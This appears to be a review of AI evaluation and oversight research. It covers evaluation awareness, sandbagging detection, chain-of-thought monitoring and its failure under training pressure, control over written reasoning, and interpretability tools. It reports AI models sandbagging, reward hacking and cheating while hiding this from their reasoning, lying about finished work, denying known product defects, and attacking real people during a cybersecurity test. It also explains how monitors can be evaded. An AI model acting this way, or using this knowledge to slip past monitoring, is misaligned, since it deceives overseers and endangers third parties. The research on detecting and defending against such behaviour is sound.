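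The 96% figure shows that Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered whether it was being tested, but not that it can reliably identify a test. To know whether it can tell tests from real use, we also need the false-alarm rate, which is how often it wonders about tests in comparable real use.

### Mentioning a test and acting on the thought

A model may notice a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

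*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares how AI agents behave in tests and in real use. It covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in tests than in comparable real situations, although one might expect models to behave best when they think someone is watching.

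Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the test's objective incorrectly. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test can therefore look less safe than it is.

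One newer model seems to behave better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line announced a test and also hinted at what it measured.

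Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a set of such traps. But it exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Opus 5.5. Its good record on the traps may therefore partly reflect that it is better at spotting them. peralice calls the findings tentative, and the comparison with and without the added line covers only one task.

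Developers seldom report how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour, though this matters most for interpreting a test. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% in the table refers to transcripts in which the thought of being tested influenced a choice, but that choice might have been to take more care, to try harder or to treat a danger as unreal.

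Without that information, people can disagree about what an improvement means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they recognised the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

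Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its reasoning about simulation can't fully explain what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

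A model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it has not noticed one. Recognising a familiar type of question takes little reasoning, and strong models can do much harder things without writing anything down. *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a case in which Mythos behaved as if it knew about a test but left no trace of this in its chain of thought. A written remark is fairly good evidence that the model has considered whether it is being tested, but an evaluator who finds no remark has to look at activations or change the test to find out.

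### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. It matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers and regulators use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results suggesting that language models perform worse on tests that appear to be about safety than on those that appear to be about ability.

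*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by AISI and its partners, examined how well investigators can detect sandbagging. A "red team" prepared five models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Two performed below their ability on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, they had to score at least 10 percentage points higher, which showed that they had the ability. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd behaviours, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion.

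A "blue team" of three or four people, who did not know how the red team had trained the models, had to identify the sandbaggers. They could compare each model with a weaker one they knew was honest. They had 160 person-hours in which they could not train the models, then another 80 in which they could.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two models correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling every model honest.

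UK AISI counts ten detection methods in the study, some of which the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew the answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed sandbagging and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Prompting the model to do its best | Unreliable |
| Posing as different kinds of user | No promise |
| Probes for deception | Correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but also gave false alarms |
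| Probes for sandbagging | Some promise, after the game |
| Adding noise inside the model ("fuzzing") | Some promise, after the game |
| Breaking activations into recurring patterns | Some promise, after the game |
| Training on a correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in every sandbagger, but sometimes improved honest models too |
| Training on answers from other tests | Ineffective |
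| Training the model not to refuse | Ineffective |

The methods that relied on outputs alone failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well, as one would expect from Mahran's theory. Training on answers from the same test was the most effective method and needed only one example. It is better for measuring ability than for catching sandbaggers, because a rise in the score does not show why the score had been low. That reason is not needed to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities.

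The game was harder than real life in some ways and easier in others. The red team built the underperformance into the models directly, so the models did not reason about it in writing, and the investigators could not catch it by reading their reasoning. But a model that relies on a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms because of its own goals. The tests also had clear right answers. The study used ten models, including those in a trial round, which is too few to give reliable detection rates.

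### Making tests harder to recognise

The inequality above gives a strong reason to make tests more realistic, since the less information a model has about the test, the less its behaviour can differ. But more capable models may need subtler changes. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models relied mainly on the format of a prompt, and that a few phrases produced most of the signal. Models approaching 12 billion weights showed more reasoning about the situation and more memory of known benchmarks, and rewording a few phrases would do little to reduce either.

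Brazilek and Ornament describe a more basic objection. A model with bad aims might behave well by default and act on those aims only when it was sure that it was in real use. It would pass a perfectly realistic test, because it could not be sure that the test was real use. They suggest making real use look more like a test, so that the model is never sure. This might restrain such a model, but more doubt about what is real could make some other systems more dangerous. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated.

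### Watching real use

Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by observing systems at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use alongside fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the tests alone would have made all six models look worse than they were in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that controlling advanced AI should depend mainly on releasing systems in stages and watching them in use.

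Real use rarely includes the situations that worry evaluators most, and nobody can safely arrange them. If a system did something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, an observer would need to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. By then, the harm might already have happened. The observer would also have to recognise the behaviour without the known right answer that a test provides. A system that knows it is being monitored may also change its behaviour. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

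### Suppressing the internal sense of a test

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to weaken its representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. After they adjusted its activations, it behaved during a test as it did with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* reports that combining such adjustments with edits to the prompts changed small models' behaviour in about 71% of cases, in a test on 200 prompts that had strongly triggered evaluation awareness.

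Hua and colleagues could check their result because they had built the difference into the model and knew how it behaved with real users. With an ordinary model, a change in behaviour after the adjustment might reveal how the model acts in real use. Or the adjustment might have weakened something related, such as general caution, and produced behaviour that never occurs outside the experiment. Unchanged behaviour is also inconclusive, because the researchers may have missed part of the representation. A useful comparison is to adjust the activations by the same amount in random directions. If that changes the model's behaviour just as much, the cause is probably the disturbance itself.

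## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Watching a system in real use avoids some of the problems with tests, but the system can write more than people can read. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, produces about 4,500 words a minute. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 18 minutes to read what the model wrote in one. If a company ran 1,000 copies at once, it would need 18,000 people reading all the time to keep up, and more if they also took time to think about what they read.

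Developers therefore leave most of the reading to a monitor, usually another language model, which can keep up because models read much faster than they write. How well monitoring works depends on the system's monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

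### How a monitor works

A monitor may read a system's actions (its tool calls, their results and its final answer), its chain of thought, or both. The monitor's instructions describe what to look for, such as signs of sabotage, and it returns a score for how suspicious the record is. If the score passes a threshold, software raises an alarm. The operator can then block the action, have the system try again or send the record to a person.

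Developers can set the threshold by running the monitor on a large sample of ordinary use and choosing a score that only a tolerable share of harmless records exceeds. They then measure how many known cases of misbehaviour trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but causes more false alarms. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented figures for a million tasks, 100 of which involve misbehaviour.

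| Threshold (0 to 100) | Misbehaviour caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 of 100 | 2% | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| 80 | 85 of 100 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 95 | 60 of 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 38% |

If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 3,350 hours at the lowest threshold and about 27 at the highest. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if an alarm only makes the model try again, which uses few resources.

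*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a single score for comparing models and monitors. The score is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. The score stays the same if misbehaviour becomes rarer, which makes it fairer than F1, a common measure that depends partly on the share of alarms that are correct. If a monitor is right about 99% of bad cases and 99% of harmless ones, its F1 is 0.99 when half of all cases are bad but only 0.17 when one in a thousand is.

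The drawback is that the new score doesn't reflect what share of alarms are false. In the table, the lowest threshold scores 0.93 and the highest 0.60, although more than 99% of the alarms at the lowest threshold are false. Anyone running a monitor still needs to know how rare the misbehaviour is.

### Why the reasoning should be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that written reasoning should reveal what a model is doing, partly because the text serves as working memory for long reasoning. A plan that needs many steps should therefore leave some trace there. The paper considers it likely that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to go unnoticed, require this kind of planning, but calls the question open. The paper also assumes that models mostly use words as people do, because they learned them from human writing.

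The other reason is that models tend to write down what they intend even when they don't need to. For example, models that were about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* attributes this to reinforcement learning, which normally rewards only the final result. Training therefore doesn't penalise what the model writes on the way, and it favours reasoning that helps the model reach the answer.

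These two reasons support different conclusions. When a task is too long for a model to do without writing, the absence of a harmful plan from the text is some evidence that there was no plan. If the model could have done the task without writing, an incriminating passage is still informative, but the lack of one is little evidence that there was no plan. According to the position paper, monitoring does not by itself provide strong evidence of safety in such cases. This limitation will apply to more tasks as the no-CoT time horizon grows.

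### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

Guan and colleagues tested how much the reasoning adds. They used GPT-5 as the monitor and let it see only the actions, only the reasoning, or everything. The main difficulty was knowing the right answer, since nobody can look up why a model did something. They used three kinds of test to get around this:

- In some tests, the result itself proves the misbehaviour. If a programming task is impossible and the model's program passes anyway, the model must have subverted the tests.
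- Other tests use problems that have only a few known solutions. One asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, was moving if it travelled 1,000 metres before decaying. A correct answer almost certainly required a result from relativity, so the monitor looks for one in the reasoning.
- The third kind changes something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to say whether the hint influenced the model.

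For the third kind, suppose a question has four options, and a model picks each 25% of the time without a hint. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The hint caused 80/85, or 94%, of those choices. But an evaluator sees only the rise from 25% to 85%, and can infer only that the hint caused at least 60/85, or 71%. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor full credit for detection once it flags 71% of the hinted answers. In this example, the monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full credit.

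The estimate is also unreliable if the hint hardly changes the model's answers, because random variation can then look like an effect. In April 2026 the group released much of its test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a new way to filter out such cases.

Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitors given only actions or short reasoning did so poorly that Guan and colleagues doubted such monitoring could make future systems safe to use. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may understand other OpenAI models unusually well. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception to the general pattern. It was relatively easy to monitor from its actions but had the least informative reasoning of the models tested.

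The misses fit the argument about working memory. In the tests where the result proved the misbehaviour, the researchers found clear misses only on tasks with broken tools or missing information, where a model could falsely claim to have finished. Such a lie takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to write about it first.

A developer can make a system easier to monitor by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model used this way could often match a larger model's ability, but needed more computation to do so. They call this extra computation a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helped in many of the tests.

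### What the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Monitoring requires less, because an incomplete account can still contain what a monitor needs. But tests of faithfulness show how much an observer can conclude when the text doesn't mention something.

The best-known test is in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

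Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint influenced the answer falls only from 50% to 43%. The experiment is weaker evidence about complicated plans, since a model can adopt a suggested answer without any reasoning. Both models tested are also far less capable than current ones.

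The problem persists in later models. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov describes a case from Anthropic's April 2026 system card in which the model's internal activity seemed to contain thoughts about what a grader would check that its written reasoning did not mention. One case is too little to support akulakov's conclusion that the chain of thought does not reveal the model's thinking, particularly as the reading of the internal activity is also an interpretation. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that the written reasoning is informative often enough to be worth reading.

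### A motive that a model seems to reject

Even complete and readable reasoning can leave a model's intentions unclear. In an invented example, a model in training believes one answer is right but another is expected. It reasons that giving the expected answer will stop training from removing its honesty. It then appears to dismiss this thought but gives the expected answer anyway.

The written reasoning is consistent with several explanations of the model's answer. The motive the model rejected may have influenced it anyway. The model may instead have wanted the reward, or decided that the task called for the expected answer. It may also have settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

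Written reasoning is also a kind of behaviour, and more than one motive can produce it, so reading the passage more carefully won't show which motive did. An investigator might find out by running the same task many times and telling the model in half of the runs that the result would not affect its training. If the model was giving the expected answer to protect its honesty, it should give that answer less often in those runs, provided that it believed what it was told.

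*Why do models task game* (2026) used this approach to study models that exploit the way a task is scored. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did so depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. That is good evidence that it wasn't following a crude habit. Such experiments show which motives tend to affect a model's choices, but they can't show for certain which motive led to its behaviour in a single past episode.

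### Words with private meanings

A monitor also has to understand the language a model reasons in. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons honestly in French when its monitor can't read French. The reasoning may contain all the information, but this monitor can't use it.

Some reasoning models have drifted away from ordinary English. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways that their usual meanings don't explain. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* mentions illegible passages in GPT-5's reasoning but describes models' reasoning as still mostly legible. This drift can happen without any wish for secrecy, because a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to use words in their usual senses. Ordinary language is also longer than it needs to be, so pressure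 to be brief can favour a private shorthand.

An odd word might be shorthand, a meaningless habit or something that matters to the answer. Guan and colleagues suggest checking whether monitors can still predict what the model does. If the strange text hides information the monitors need, their scores should fall. With enough labelled examples, a monitor could learn that a certain odd word usually comes before cheating, without anyone knowing what the word means. This wouldn't help detect a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had yet seen.

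The same researchers deliberately rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, and some of it shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". They thought this was probably not a code but could not entirely rule it out. The tests detected that the model had become harder to monitor.

### Control over what is written

Taylor, who worked on UK AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, personally thinks that AIs that deliberately misbehave can usually still be caught, for example by reading their reasoning. Taylor also warns that catching them may be unusually easy at present. One reason is that written reasoning is less reliable if a model can decide what appears in it.

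In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a benchmark that tests whether models can control their written reasoning. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. The 13 models tested had success rates between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of a genetics problem that the model had to think about without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed instructions of this sort only 5% of the time.

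Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one OLMo-3 training run, the success rate fell more than tenfold. OpenAI considered the results reassuring but said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

Newer models have much more control over their written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the GPT-6 Astra system card, quotes figures for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this control. Their finding seems to contradict the OLMo-3 result, but that run trained a small model on mathematics, and other kinds of reinforcement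 learning may have a different effect.

Astra's monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard tests. Some scores hardly changed, and OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said monitors that see both reasoning and actions still work reliably. He attributed the fall to Astra's greater intelligence. According to the commentary, that is probably not the whole explanation, because the drop is larger than earlier trends would suggest and seems to be concentrated in tests where the reasoning might count against the model.

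The trend may differ for other developers. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues hypothesise that training pressure on the reasoning may explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more control than later Claude models.

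High control shows only that a model could shape its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the type of instruction and the type of monitoring test. A model's control score therefore can't replace a direct test of how well monitors understand it. Control also doesn't always help observers. Astra's reasoning did not become more revealing when OpenAI prompted the model to be easier to monitor.

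### How training changes the signal

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by training on it. If a reward depends on what the reasoning looks like, a model can earn it by behaving better or by no longer mentioning its bad behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides evidence of the second outcome. In the passage Cheng quotes, Google describes a small training run that put this kind of pressure on the reasoning and was unconnected with any released model. Google checked the run for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly.

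The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by about 10%. Someone who relied on the model's written reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less, even though it was cheating more.

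*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training a model to give safe-looking answers can also make its reasoning look safe, even when the reasoning itself isn't rewarded. The habit may carry over from the answers to the reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that came before it. The paper proposes two countermeasures that gave a better combination of monitorability and performance than ordinary training.

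Reinforcement learning without such pressure seems less harmful. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose at first and then mostly held steady, although it fell noticeably in the middle of the second run. These changes largely matched changes in the length of the reasoning.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that this kind of training can make reasoning easier to monitor, though very hard training problems gave hardly any benefit. Monitorability was consistently lower on harder test problems. This complicates the working-memory argument, which is strongest for hard problems. A model may need the text to solve them, but a reader may still be unable to tell from it what the model is doing.

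### Training for informative reasoning

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more informative. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly is risky, because the model may learn to suit that particular monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer, using no monitor and no examples of misbehaviour.

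The model answers the same question several times, and the training procedure checks how probable each answer would be after the reasoning from every attempt. The reward for an attempt is

(1/L) · [ln p(answer | its own reasoning) − ln(average p(answer | reasoning) over all attempts)]

where L is the number of tokens in the answer, and every probability also depends on the question. Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero. This means that on a question the model always answers the same way, even honest and complete reasoning earns nothing.

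On average, this reward estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, given the question. The method focuses on the less informative attempts, so a model can't do well just by improving reasoning that was already clear. It also penalises the model if a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different answers, which discourages the model from giving words new private meanings.

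Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair models whose reasoning had become less informative. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks without revealing this in its reasoning. Another, playing a customer-support agent, denied product defects that it knew about. The last column gives the results of simply rewarding longer reasoning.

| Measure | Before | New method | Longer reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
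| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Programs that were correct | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms about programs | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Defects that the agent denied | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |

Longer reasoning reduced denials further, but only because that agent refused to answer in 67% of cases. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but its false-alarm rate rose to 20.1%.

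Before the training, the monitor missed cheating in about 85 of every 100 programs, compared with 17 afterwards, mostly because the model cheated less. If the model had cheated as often as before and only the monitor had improved, the monitor would still have missed 54. Anwar and colleagues found that the training mainly led the model to write reasoning that already produced correct programs, and did less to expose its old strategy. This is good for safety, but it means the new reasoning is not a reliable guide to what the earlier version of the model had been doing.

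A third test used a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to shorten its reasoning. A judge model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability combined. On difficult science questions, the shortening had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The reward for longer reasoning did about as well there, so this gain may not be specific to the new method.

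The method also helped with a small model whose reasoning had not been degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75%, from 68% to 73% and from 65% to 70%, although the reasoning had become shorter. The reasoning did not measurably influence the answers any more than before. The monitor seems to have done better because the model was less likely to write that it would comply with a harmful request and then give a safe answer.

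*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that even when a model's written reasoning contains more information, a monitor can fail to extract it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes a different approach, training models to reveal when a change in the prompt has influenced them. Anwar and colleagues have not yet established whether their gains would persist after further training or with a model that actively tried to avoid detection. They expect both questions to become more important as models get better at reasoning without writing.

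## Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor can read only what a model writes, but the model computes activations for every token, whether or not it writes about its reasons. Someone who can record those activations has a second source of evidence. However, each activation is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and every method of interpreting them can give wrong results.

### Probes and steering

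A linear probe tests whether activations contain one particular piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers collect activations from examples with known labels and fit the formula

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, b is a single number, and σ turns the total into a probability. Take an invented activation of only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, −1, 2) and b = −1. The total is 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the probe gives a probability of 95%.

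A probe should work on new examples, but even one that does may have learned the task on its own. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word has a randomly chosen label and only memorising can help. Scores of 90% on the real task and 55% on the control would be much more convincing than 95% and 90%, which would show very little.

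Properties of the text can also create misleading patterns. Before Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for answer length, harder problems seemed to make the path of the activations less direct. After the correction, they found that harder problems made the path more direct.

Steering tests whether a representation affects what the model does. Researchers record activations for two sets of prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one average from the other to get a vector v. While the model processes a new prompt, they add αv to its activations, where α sets the strength, and see how the output changes. If a random vector works just as well, or the output turns into nonsense, they can't conclude anything about what v represents.

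### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns, or features, without any labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. In one common form,

f = ReLU(Eh + c) and ĥ = Df + d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f gives the strength of every feature, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from those strengths. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise

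|h − ĥ|² + λ · (sum of the strengths in f).

The first part penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy.

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. The name is a guess, and it is probably wrong if the feature stays inactive on new texts about the same subject, or if strengthening it has no related effect on the model's output. Whatever the reconstruction ĥ leaves out remains unexplained, and a rare concept may have no feature at all. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work on a version of the method that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

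### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

The researchers first trained 30 million features to replace the model's ordinary units, producing a "replacement model" that behaves roughly like the original. For each prompt, they added correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. They also copied which earlier tokens the original model drew on, so the graph doesn't explain why it drew on those tokens. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, dropped the minor connections, and grouped features with similar meanings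 by hand.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the longer path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". If it had used only the shortcut, swapping the state features should not have produced the capital of California.

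Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of the computation.

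### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known of these graphs is for the prompt "36+59=", which the model correctly completed with 95. The graph has two paths that run in parallel:

| Stage | Approximate path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combining them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 + 9 |
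| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, and to combine the last digit it gets from that table, 5, with an estimate of the total, 92. Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

To find out what each feature responded to, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the pairs that activated the feature. They also found the "6 + 9" feature active outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36, so the last digit comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies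 the last digit.

They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for this second conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and separately developed its own way of doing addition during training. The false explanation therefore needn't involve an intention to mislead.

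The evidence that the model uses the two paths is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't carry, because a graph leaves out much of the computation, and carrying could happen in the part left out. The answers alone would give very little evidence about which method the model used. Carrying and the two-path method both give 95 when they work, and an answer of 85 could come from forgetting to carry or from a poor estimate of the total.

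### Models that describe activations

Reading features and graphs takes expert work. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles trained on a varied mix of tasks worked on unfamiliar material and matched or beat the best earlier methods on auditing tests.

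An oracle's answer can depend on how the researcher words the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and found that simple rewording changed the scores by about 10% and that some wrong answers were very confident. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the precaution of asking several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also not good evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

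The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no question. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average |h − ĥ|²) / (average |h − h̄|²)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average of all activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. The two models first practise on summaries of texts written by Claude, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a better copy and raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

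A high score could come from a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions matched something that affected the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme then changed as intended about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were the most common endings.

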